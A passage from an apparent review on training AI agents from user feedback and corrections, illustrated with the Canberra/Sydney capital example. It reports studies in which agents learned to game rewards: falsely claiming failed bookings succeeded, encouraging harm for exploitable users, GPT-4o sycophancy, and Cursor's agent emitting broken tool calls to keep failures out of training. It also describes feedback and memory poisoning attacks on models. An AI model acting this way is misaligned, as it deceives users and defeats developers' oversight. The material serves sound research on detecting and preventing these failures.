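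Some methods create this dependence deliberately. *Text2Grad* (2025) matches each phrase of a critique to the words it concerns and turns the phrase into a reward for those words. This locates the error in a long answer, and *Text2Grad* reports better results on summarisation, code generation and question answering than training on a single score. But if the critique wrongly says that "Canberra" should be "Sydney", the reward will penalise "Canberra". A checker would have to catch the false correction before it became a reward.

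For short factual questions, a developer who has an answer key doesn't need corrections. If the key lists Canberra, the developer can train the agent on that answer directly. In the 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues, direct training on 10,000 known answers reached 47.6%, compared with 44.1% for the human comments and rewards combined. An independent score is more useful when checking an answer is easier than writing one. A program may have tests but no model solution, and a mathematics problem may have a known result but no worked explanation. In question answering, the closest equivalent is a long answer whose individual facts can be confirmed by a search.

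Many questions have no such check. "Why did Australia build a new capital?" has many acceptable answers, and no program can compare them all with a key. Song and colleagues also trained models to write stories and used a language model to judge them. On a scale from 1 to 10, GRPO on first attempts scored 6.8, self-distillation 8.8 and critique prediction 8.4. On a second test covering many other kinds of writing, the same models scored 5.9, 6.7 and 6.4. So RLTF can work with a judge's scores, but judging a story doesn't require checking facts, as judging an answer would.

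A judge doesn't have to be perfect, because random errors weaken the protection without reversing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If seven of eight first attempts give the answer Canberra, their expected mean reward is 0.825. Relative to that mean, a second attempt with the answer Sydney scores 0.30 − 0.825 = −0.525 on average, so training still makes it less likely.

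Errors that the judge shares with the user are more dangerous. If the judge also tends to treat Sydney as the capital, it might accept Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra 40%. The expected baseline is then 0.425, so Sydney gets +0.175 and Canberra −0.025, and more samples only make the agent learn the mistake more reliably. Common misconceptions are the most likely source of such errors, because a judge trained on people's writing may have learned them too. For an open question, the developer would need evidence independent of both the user and the judge, such as a retrieved document or a human expert, before relying on the score to guard against these errors.

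## Testing what the agent has learned

Whichever method the developer chose, they can tell what the agent learned only by checking its answers. The five tests below apply to the correction about Canberra, and the agent can fail each one for a different reason.

| Test | What to ask | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Second attempt | "What is the capital of Australia?" with the correction in the prompt | The agent can't use the correction, or rejects it |
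| Later first attempt | The same question in a new conversation | The agent used the correction but didn't keep it |
| Paraphrase | "Which city is Australia's capital?" | The agent learned one form of words |
| Dependent question | "Which state or territory contains Australia's capital?" | The agent can state the fact but not use it |
| Unrelated question | "What is the largest city in Australia?" or "What is the capital of Japan?" | Learning this fact damaged other answers |

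Running the tests in this order saves work, because if the agent still answers "Sydney" with the correction in its context, a self-teacher has no corrected answer to teach, and the later tests will probably fail too.

### The second attempt

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the first test under very favourable conditions in *Feedback Friction*. They used nine tasks, including the trivia sets TriviaQA and PopQA, the science test GPQA and the AIME mathematics competition. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini was given the right answer and explained the error, and the model being tested tried again, for up to ten rounds. A filter masked the right answer in the feedback. For the Australia question, GPT-4.1 mini might explain that Sydney is only the largest city and that the capital lies inland, but the filter would mask the word "Canberra".

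Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. None reached the accuracy they would have had if they had used all the feedback. The best models fell 15 to 25% short on AIME and 3 to 8% short on GPQA.

Another model then sorted by cause the errors that the two Claude versions never fixed. On TriviaQA, it attributed about 72% to resistance, meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to use it, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Across four datasets, resistance accounted for 62.8% to 100% of the remaining errors. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked.

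"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of the trivia errors, since a model that doesn't know the answer can't always work it out from a hint. But missing knowledge can't explain the errors on multiple-choice questions. A model that ruled out each rejected option would find the right one of four by its fourth try, yet the models often repeated the same one or two options. Jiang and colleagues found no link between resistance and the models' confidence or how well known the subject of a question was. Discarding answers that had already failed reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

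Those models are old now, and a correction that names Canberra is easier to use. Even so, the full fix didn't always work in the planted-error experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. *Seq@K* (2026) describes revisions that repeat the failed attempt exactly, and others that follow the feedback but break something that was right. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models that call software tools became more likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail. They repeated the call token for token on 19% of items. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the prompt, where the models could copy it.

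The test should score the new answer and ignore any thanks or apology that comes with it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) required a mathematics solver to acknowledge each critique, and the share of problems it solved fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could acknowledge a critique without changing its solution.

The test also needs a comparison with a plain retry. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) found that repeated attempts explain a large share of the improvement over several turns. If the agent answers "Canberra" 40% of the time after "Try again" and 90% of the time after the correction (invented figures), the correction added 50 percentage points more than the plain retry.

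An agent that fails this test may need training in how to use feedback before it learns any particular fact. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated lessons in mathematics. The models also got better at using feedback on programming problems, and training on programming helped with mathematics.

### A later first attempt

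For the second test, the developer opens a new conversation and asks the original question without the correction. An agent that passed the first test may still fail this one, as RLTF's comparison of first and second attempts showed.

One right answer after a correction is weak evidence that the agent has learned, because the developer chose the question after the agent had got it wrong. Suppose the agent says Canberra 30% of the time when asked for Australia's capital. Users correct it when it says Sydney, but even if it learns nothing from the correction, it will still say Canberra 30% of the time on a retest. The developer should therefore ask the question several times and give the same retest to an agent that never trained on the correction.

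Reading the answers can reveal other problems. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trained models with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method closely related to SDPO in which the self-teacher receives an expert's answer instead of feedback. The trained models sometimes began with "Based on the text...", a phrase copied from the self-teacher, although their prompt contained no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training loss mostly stopped this.

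### Other wordings

An agent can answer the original question correctly and fail when the wording changes. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, trained models on false statements about capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and tested them with five wordings. With 500 false statements per country, two small models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases but did so on all five wordings in only 30.3%. The same gap could appear when an agent learns a true fact.

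The test should score written answers, since those are what users see. Tian and Rizoiu often compared the probabilities that a model gave to two named cities, which is like offering a choice between Canberra and Sydney. In one set of control models, the true capital ranked higher in 64 of 66 comparisons, but only 15 of the 66 answers the models wrote freely began with it. Another 39 began with a statement about a different country.

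For Australia, the paraphrases could include "Name the capital of the Commonwealth of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia, right?" These paraphrases must not appear in the training material. If the agent uses a correction memory, a failure on one of them usually means that the search didn't find the entry.

### Questions that depend on the fact

If Canberra is Australia's capital, then the capital is in the Australian Capital Territory and not in New South Wales. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for such consequences. It tested knowledge editing, which changes a chosen fact in a model, and found that prominent methods often failed to update related facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) found that most editing methods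 made answers to multi-step questions worse.

More recent training methods have done better. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. They tested it with direct questions, such as which regions an earthquake had affected, and with indirect questions that depended on the new facts without naming them, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025. Ordinary fine-tuning on question-answer pairs reached 80% on both kinds, while SDFT reached 89% on direct questions and 98% on indirect ones. Both methods trained on many questions about each article, whereas the Australia correction is a single sentence.

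Tian and Rizoiu's October 2026 study gives the strongest reason not to stop at direct questions. They built a game called Guess the Capital, in which a fixed program has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards, using only the model's answers to seven questions of the form "Is the capital of Australia one of these four cities?" Each card has its own pattern of right answers, and any two cards differ on four of the seven questions. The program picks the card whose pattern best fits the model's answers, so a single wrong answer can't change the result. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

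The correction experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and worked like this:

1. One copy of the model trained on true statements about capitals. Another trained on the same material with the capitals of 11 countries swapped among them.
2. Both copies then received 2,048 training updates that included the true statements.
3. The researchers compared the copies on direct questions and in the game. They repeated the whole procedure three times, with different countries.

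After correction, the copies that had learned false capitals preferred the true ones in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, they scored 10.8%, slightly worse than guessing, while clean copies given the same corrections scored 88.4%.

The corrected copies had not gone back to the false capitals, which made up only 25 of their 825 choices in the game. Their yes-or-no answers had become nearly useless, since they answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and 49.0% of those where it was wrong. They did badly even when the true and false capitals were in the same group of four, where believing either one would have led to the right answer.

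Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the factual answer but not the decisions built on it. They attribute the loss to the earlier false training, because the clean copies went through the same correction and could still play. Further training without the target facts also did much less harm to the copies with the false capitals. But those copies had scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game before the correction, so the correction seems to have broken an ability they had, rather than merely failed to carry over to the game. Asking only "What is the capital of France?" would have shown the improvement and missed this loss.

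This severe result comes from three runs of one small model, which was trained on repeated plain statements, not users' replies. In a milder version, the false statements were added to the true ones instead of replacing them, and game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7% after correction. That version may be closer to the situation of an agent that says Sydney is Australia's capital, since the agent has probably also read many true statements about Canberra. In similar experiments with Llama and Gemma, even the clean copies lost the ability to make such decisions, so the researchers couldn't attribute the loss to the false training.

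Dependent questions should also come in two forms, one that asks only for the final answer and one that asks the agent to first state the fact the answer depends on. On four questions about the currency used in a country's capital, a model trained on false capitals gave the true currency when asked only for the answer. When told to name the capital first, it gave the false city and that city's currency. Four questions are too few to show how common this is.

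For longer answers, the scorer should look for the claim as well as the exact words. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading Facebook posts about 183 supposed arson arrests during Australia's bushfires. In 15 of 36 answers, the models said that people had been arrested for arson, but only seven of those answers gave the number 183, so searching for the number would have missed the other eight. Similarly, an answer that places Australia's parliament in Sydney repeats the mistake of treating Sydney as the capital, even if it doesn't call it that.

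### Unrelated answers and forgetting

Forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting, is a loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. It happens because the same weights produce every answer, so an update that makes the agent more likely to answer "Canberra" can also affect its answers about Tokyo or algebra. A correction memory doesn't change the weights, so it can't cause forgetting, though irrelevant entries can still make answers worse.

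Research on knowledge editing measures whether a correction affects unrelated answers by using locality, the share of those answers that stay the same. Fixing a wrong answer lowers this score and leaving it wrong does not, so a developer also needs to know which answers were right before the correction.

Ordinary fine-tuning usually makes a model forget more than reinforcement learning does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better. Forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its original probabilities on the new task, measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model, whereas fine-tuning can pull the model towards text it would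 never have written.

*OPDArena* (October 2026) found the same pattern after training on mathematics. Reinforcement learning left accuracy in other areas close to the original, while fine-tuning generally lowered it more. The paper also tested students that learned from their own answers, as in SDPO, but with an already trained copy of the model as teacher. These students generally forgot more when the teacher had been trained by fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so learning from one's own answers isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

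The evidence on self-distillation conflicts. A model trained with SDFT learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost each skill once training moved to the next. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, September 2026) reports a broader comparison with 1,200 training runs. Fine-tuning gave the best results on the new task in eight of ten combinations of model and task, but it lowered scores on general tests by 3 to 21 points. For the same amount of learning, most versions of self-distillation preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than fine-tuning did.

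Some of the tasks contradicted what the models already did, for example by requiring arithmetic in base nine. On these tasks, accuracy was higher by a median of 8 points when the self-teacher wrote the training answers than when the student did, and forgetting was almost the same. Correcting "Sydney" to "Canberra" also contradicts what the model already does, so this result may be a reason not to rely only on re-scoring "Sydney", as SDPO does. However, the self-teacher in the main experiments saw a full reference answer, not a user's correction.

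*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result with SDPO. The researchers trained a model on mathematics, then science, then tool use, then programming. After the first stage, the model trained using SDPO with a frozen self-teacher scored 56.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of training, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the untrained model's 32.7%, and it scored only 9.9% on tool use. With a self-teacher that moved by 5% per step, the model collapsed after the third stage. The model trained with GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the untrained model in every category.

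SDFT's experiment used different tasks and gave its self-teacher different information, so both results can be right. Reinforcement learning currently looks the safest of the three for a long series of updates, if a reliable reward exists.

Wang and colleagues also found the most damage on tasks that partly resembled the training material, and less on very similar or very different ones. If single facts behave the same way, questions about other capitals and other Australian cities are at greater risk than questions about algebra. The test should include many questions about those capitals and cities.

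### A minimal evaluation

A developer can combine the four tests that don't show the agent the correction into one evaluation. Suppose the agent trains on 200 accepted corrections. For each correction, the test set has the original question, one paraphrase and one dependent question. It also has 1,000 unrelated questions, a few hundred of them near neighbours. Only the original questions appear in training.

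The developer tests the agent before and after training. The developer also trains a control copy for the same number of steps and with the same settings, but on ordinary material without the corrections. The developer then counts how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong.

| Questions | Number | Control, wrong to right | Control, right to wrong | Corrected agent, wrong to right | Corrected agent, right to wrong |
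|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 200 | 20 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 200 | 20 | 5 | 120 | 5 |
| Dependent | 200 | 15 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Unrelated | 1,000 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 1,600 | 75 | 45 | 340 | 125 |

The corrected agent gained a net 215 right answers, or 13.4 percentage points, while the control gained 1.9 points. On unrelated questions, however, the corrected agent lost 60 right answers, or 6 points, while the control lost only half a point. Most of the corrected agent's loss therefore came from the corrections rather than from training itself.

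The total looks good because more than a third of the test questions concern corrected facts. In real use, that share might be 1%. Out of 10,000 questions, 100 would concern corrected facts, and the agent would get about 75 more of them right. It would get about 594 more of the other 9,900 wrong. Overall, it would give roughly 519 fewer right answers, even though its test score had risen.

A net gain within one row can also hide new errors. The dependent questions have a net gain of 10, but 30 answers that used to be right are now wrong. The developer should read those 30, since they may share a cause, such as a new tendency to avoid the largest city.

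If training had no real effect, chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about the square root of their sum. For the corrected agent's unrelated answers, that is √120, or about 11, so the actual difference of 60 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The control's difference of 5 is less than the roughly 7 expected by chance.

Scores on the unrelated questions should also be broken down by subject. Tian and Rizoiu tested a larger Qwen model that had been trained on false capitals. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, it scored 0.5 points higher overall than a copy that had received only instruction training, but 16 points lower on global facts and 15 points lower on abstract algebra.

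In the same study, the model's overall score fell 4.4 points after training, but it was only 0.3 points below that of a control copy trained in the same way on true capitals. Without the control, the false statements would have seemed responsible for the whole loss.

The developer should repeat the evaluation after every round of training and compare the results with those of the original agent as well as the previous version. A drop in performance too small to notice in one round can add up over weeks of nightly training.

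## What happens when wrong corrections are learned

A false lesson does the most damage when an agent trains repeatedly on its own accepted answers, because each version learns from the previous version's answers. If the checker wrongly accepts "Sydney", the next version is more likely to give that answer again, and the checker may accept it again.

### Small errors over many nights

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed this process through 127 training runs of up to a year. The models were small, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and the users were simulated. None of the runs involved question answering. In 115 of them, the agent worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it had to find and buy a product that matched a request. Each day went like this:

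1. The agent attempted 30 shopping tasks, and the simulated user reacted to each result.
2. A checker decided which attempts became lessons.
3. Overnight, a program fine-tuned a low-rank adapter on the new lessons and some recent older ones.
4. On most mornings, the agent took a test of 50 other tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

A wrong lesson in this study was a failed attempt that the checker marked as a success. The equivalent in question answering is a user replying "Great, thanks" to the wrong answer "Sydney".

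The first experiment compared different checkers over 14 days, with five runs for each. One run crashed and is left out of the table.

| What decided the lessons | Average score on day 14 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome, from the shop's own scoring | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| The user's stated verdict | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| The agent's own judgment | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| The agent's own judgment, with the user's words | 23.1 | 17.0 |
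| No training | 14.2 | 2.2 |

The agents that judged their own work learned quickly at first. By day 7, they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. The scores of all nine then fell, one of them to 0. In five year-long runs, agents that judged their own work with the user's words peaked at about 52 on day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A single year-long run trained on true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after the second week. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, and scores fell with all of them.

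The rule that used the stated verdict accepted only explicit praise and never misclassified it, so it let no failures through. But it produced at most seven lessons per run in two weeks. Three runs reached 54 to 61 and the other two stayed at 14 to 19, so none was close to the average of 41.6.

Wrong corrections may not explain the whole gap between agents trained on true outcomes and agents trained on their own judgments. When a checker other than true outcomes rejected an attempt, the agent tried again and also trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts. The agents trained on true outcomes did neither, and Kongsilp didn't test these two differences separately.

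The skill involved, completing a purchase, was also very simple. Before training, the agent bought something in only 19% of test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. The agents whose scores collapsed had mostly stopped buying anything. Losing this habit is different from learning a false fact, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so agents may not learn false facts at the same speed.

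### Polite thanks for a failure

An agent that misjudges its own attempts might do better with a separate checker. Kongsilp built one, called a feedback sense, from another 0.6-billion-parameter model. It reads the request, what the user did next, and the user's words, but not what the agent did. It labels the attempt right, acceptable, partly wrong or wrong, or abstains if the user's reaction is unclear. The checker's weights stay fixed during a run, so training the agent can't change how the checker labels attempts.

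There were three versions:

- The first learned from about 45,500 reactions, most of them real users' messages with labels from an existing dataset.
- The second learned from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which labelled reactions from six datasets and wrote extra examples of difficult ones, such as sarcasm.
- The third first asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result at all. It scores the attempt only if the answer is yes.

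Kongsilp tested the first version with a user who reacted plainly, and the other two with a user who could also be polite, vague or silent. Kongsilp ran each version five times.

| Version | Average score on day 14 | Average with true outcomes | Runs that collapsed to between 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, plain user | 39.7 | 62.0 | 0 |
| Second, realistic user | 22.5 | 62.0 | 3 |
| Third, realistic user | 45.1 | 62.8 | 1 |

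The three collapses with the second version happened after a single night of training. In one case, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 and the agent bought nothing. The shopper said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The checker gave this the top score, with 92% confidence. Each of the three agents trained on one to three such failures on the first night. After that, they produced almost nothing but failures, and at least 96% of everything they trained on was a failure.

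A new training schedule, which counted each lesson once and trained the agent only after five new lessons, reduced the collapses from three to two. Distinguishing thanks for the effort from approval of the result helped more. On recorded reactions from these runs, the second version misclassified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 1.0% for the third. However, the third version missed more real approval, recognizing 59% of plain acceptances compared with the second version's 70%.

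This comparison is somewhat biased towards the third version, because Kongsilp designed it after seeing the second one fail and its labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the loafers case. A larger model alone doesn't solve the problem. Even with the new guide, Qwen3-32B read about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval, although it had written them itself.

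For a question-answering agent, the dangerous reply is one such as "Thanks anyway, I'll look it up." A developer can look for this problem by checking a random sample of accepted lessons against independent evidence, paying most attention to the first night's lessons. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used any version of the feedback sense, seven had a failed attempt among the first night's lessons. Six of those seven collapsed, and none of the other 13 did.

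Across 97 two-week runs in WebShop, agents with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 means the two orders are exactly opposite, and −0.61 without the runs that used true outcomes. Part of this relationship is circular, because a collapsed agent can produce only failures for the checker to accept. The first-night comparison is better evidence that learning from failures lowers scores, because the agents all started at about the same level.

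### When correct lessons are too few

Keeping failures out wasn't enough to preserve what the agents had learned. Four of the five runs with the third version scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. By day 60, they had fallen to between 9 and 22, while agents trained on true outcomes still averaged 61.8.

Only 2 to 10% of the four agents' lessons were failures. But the checker accepted just two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when acceptance depended on the true outcome. The shortage of lessons is an obvious possible cause of the decline, though some agents in the earlier experiments had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp suggests limiting an agent trained on true outcomes to two lessons a day, which would show whether the shortage alone causes the decline.

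The four agents lost an average of less than one point a day, which a 50-task test can't reliably detect. If the developer compared each version with the best earlier one, an alarm set at a five-point drop would catch a loss of 0.8 points a day after about a week. The alarm would never catch this loss if they compared each version only with the previous day's.

### When the user can't see the failure

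The WebShop user always knew whether the purchase was right. In the last experiment, Kongsilp removed this advantage by using τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database. The customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, saw the conversation but not the database.

In one conversation, the customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said "That is all I needed." The third version of the feedback sense correctly classified this as sincere approval. About 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures of this kind.

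Training on customers' reactions lowered the larger model's success rate across all test tasks from 23% to 4% after 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%. With only three runs each, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The clearest difference was on airline tasks, where agents trained on true outcomes finished at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions at 2%.

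The decline with true outcomes may have come from an imbalance in the lessons, although this experiment is too small to establish the cause. Nearly three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the small model succeeded most often. Its airline score rose, while its scores fell on retail tasks and on telecom tasks, which it had not practised. A question-answering agent could have a similar problem if nearly all its accepted corrections concerned capitals.

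Question answering often resembles the database case. People usually ask for the capital of Australia because they don't know it, so they can sincerely thank the agent for "Sydney". Interpreting the reply better won't help, because the user doesn't know whether the answer is right. The warning sign is a gap between approval and accuracy on an independently checked sample. If users approve of 90% of the answers in the sample but only 70% are right, the agent shouldn't learn from their approval.

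### Learning to avoid complaints

A reward based on users' reactions can also lead the agent to get better reactions without giving better answers. Suppose the reward is 1 when the user doesn't complain and 0 when they do. Suppose also that 25% of users believe Sydney is the capital of Australia and object to "Canberra", 10% know the right answer and object to "Sydney", and the rest accept either. "Canberra" then earns an average reward of 0.75, and "Sydney" earns 0.90. If only 5% of users object to "That depends on what you mean by capital", this useless answer earns the most, 0.95.

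In an early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the agent tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error. After training, the agent claimed that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if nothing had happened.

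The researchers also created a therapy setting in which some users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users did this, the agent learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the behaviour, but treated the others appropriately. A question-answering agent might learn to say "Sydney" only to people who already seem to believe it. The evaluation should therefore include questions such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia, right?" and report their results separately, since an average over all users could hide the change.

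Williams and colleagues tried two defences. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the agent's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, filtering led the agent to switch from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded to discouraging users from booking, which the filter caught less often.

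These were old models, and the researchers chose simulated users whose ratings the agent could exploit. The experiment shows what an agent can learn from an imperfect reward, but not how often it would learn this from real users.

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. In April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The update also incorporated memory and newer training data, so the votes may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had relied too much on short-term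 feedback.

The usual tests did not reveal the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the update. The users' approval was weak evidence for releasing it, because the update had trained the model to win approval.

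*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by a team at Meta, describes a reward model trained on a million conversations, a tenth of which contained a "love" reaction. The model gave high scores to warm, emotional messages, many of them farewells, and was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. The developers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. For the Australia question, such a model might score a friendly "Sydney" above a blunt "Canberra".

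### Why a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training strengthens a preference for agreement. In a simple case, every answer that agrees with the user's mistake earns Δ more reward than every answer that corrects it. Training that maximises reward while penalising distance from the original model then has this effect:

new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × *e*<sup>βΔ</sup>

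Here β is how strongly training optimizes for the reward. Suppose a user thinks Australia's capital is Sydney and the agent agrees 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). If βΔ = 1, training raises the odds to 0.68, so the agent agrees 40% of the time. If it originally agreed 0.1% of the time, the same training raises this to only 0.27%. An agent that is already confident the capital is Canberra therefore loses much less accuracy. If correcting the user earns more reward, Δ is negative and training reduces agreement.

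The researchers tested whether real reward models score answers higher when they agree with a user's wrong belief or when they correct it. For each of a set of factual questions, they generated 64 answers of each kind. Several public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreeing answers became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

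They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asks the question rates the answer, because people may reward answers that match their own misconceptions. They didn't test this, but users who give feedback are normally rating answers to their own questions.

The paper's proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the agent more sycophantic than it was at the start. Applying it requires detecting both when the agent agrees and when the user is wrong, so it depends on the same kind of fact-checking as an ordinary correction. The paper gives a mathematical case for this particular penalty but doesn't train a model with it.

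### Avoidance in a deployed agent

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer coding agent on signals from real users and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways the agent avoided bad rewards.

The first involved broken requests to software tools. The training program originally discarded any example that contained one. The agent began producing broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of training. The team fixed this by counting the broken requests as bad examples.

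In the second case, the agent began asking the user for clarification when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on its edits to the code, so it couldn't lose reward for an edit it hadn't made. The share of replies containing an edit fell sharply. The team noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

A question-answering agent could avoid correction in the same way by asking "Do you mean the political capital or the largest city?" whenever it is unsure. It would draw fewer complaints but also give fewer direct answers, so a developer should track both, along with accuracy on checked questions. Jackson and colleagues report that one version of Composer drew 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and that 2.3% more of its edits remained in users' code. The second result makes it less likely that Composer had merely learned to avoid complaints.

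The team argues that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated benchmark, because real users want their work done. This is plausible for code that won't run, but less convincing for a factual answer whose error the user may never discover. The account also comes from the company itself and includes no figures for either fix.

### False feedback on purpose

Some false feedback is deliberate. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much such poisoning could achieve using only upvotes and downvotes on the model's answers, without written corrections.

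The study compared two levels of access. A privileged attacker could put false examples directly into the training data, while an ordinary user could only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. In the main experiments, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned and the rest came from ordinary feedback data. The model was Zephyr-7B, which is small and old.

| Attacker's access | False material | Success in multiple choice | Success in open-ended answers |
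|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Invented creatures and similar entities | 97% | 93% |
| Ordinary user | Invented creatures and similar entities | 51% or 65%, depending on the method | Little change |
| Ordinary user | False financial news | 80.7% | Little change |
| Ordinary user | Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about an invented entity 5% of the time and the false financial news 34% of the time. The increase for financial news was therefore about 47 percentage points, much less than it appears from the table alone.

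The privileged-access results show that training on ratings can change what a model says about facts as well as its style, but not that a member of the public can do the same. An attacker with ordinary access often got the model to pick the false statement from two options, but the model returned to its earlier answer when the question was open. In a preliminary test, it gave the false answer to only 16% of open questions even though 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, and attackers are unlikely to supply half of a large system's feedback.

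Insecure code was the exception, with a 60% success rate in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than making it contradict something it has learned. If so, teaching a model that Australia's capital is Sydney rather than Canberra should be hard if it has learned the capital well, and easier if it is uncertain. They didn't test well-known facts of this kind.

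Results also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used KTO, which trains on single answers labelled good or bad. With DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, the reported effect on invented entities was 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. These figures are much lower than the 51% and 65% for KTO, although the paper describes the results as comparable.

Written corrections might give an attacker more control than votes do. An attacker who can only vote has to wait for the model to produce the false answer, but one who can write corrections can supply it, for example by writing "No, it's Sydney." In a method such as SDPO, that sentence would go into the self-teacher's prompt and could directly raise the probability of "Sydney". The vote experiments can't show how large this effect would be.

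### Why more honest feedback may not help

In the multiple-choice tests on false financial news, the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this happens because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary examples concern other subjects and so don't contradict them.

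If this holds for written corrections, a developer should count how many lessons support each claim and how many people they came from. Limiting each user's share of the whole dataset would do little, because 100 votes out of 10,100 is only about 1%. Limiting how many lessons each account can contribute to one claim would make the attack harder. For example, to supply 100 lessons, an attacker would need 20 accounts if the limit were five and 100 accounts if it were one.

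The per-user limit works only if separate accounts usually belong to separate people, and it slows down an honest expert who corrects many related answers. A checker could exempt corrections it has confirmed from an independent source. Hillel and colleagues didn't test per-user limits or any other defence, so their results give a reason to try such limits but no estimate of how well they work.

General benchmarks are poor at detecting this kind of attack. On TinyMMLU, a short version of MMLU, the model scored 63.2% before the privileged attack and 62.9% after it, and scores also stayed roughly stable after the attacks by ordinary users. A developer would need to test the specific claims that received unusual amounts of feedback. If forty new accounts say that Australia's capital is Sydney, the next test should include that question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

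### False entries in a memory

An attacker can also target the agent's memory. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into three stages: the agent writes the false information into its memory, retrieves it for a later request, and changes its answer or action because of it. Stopping any one of these stages prevents the harm.

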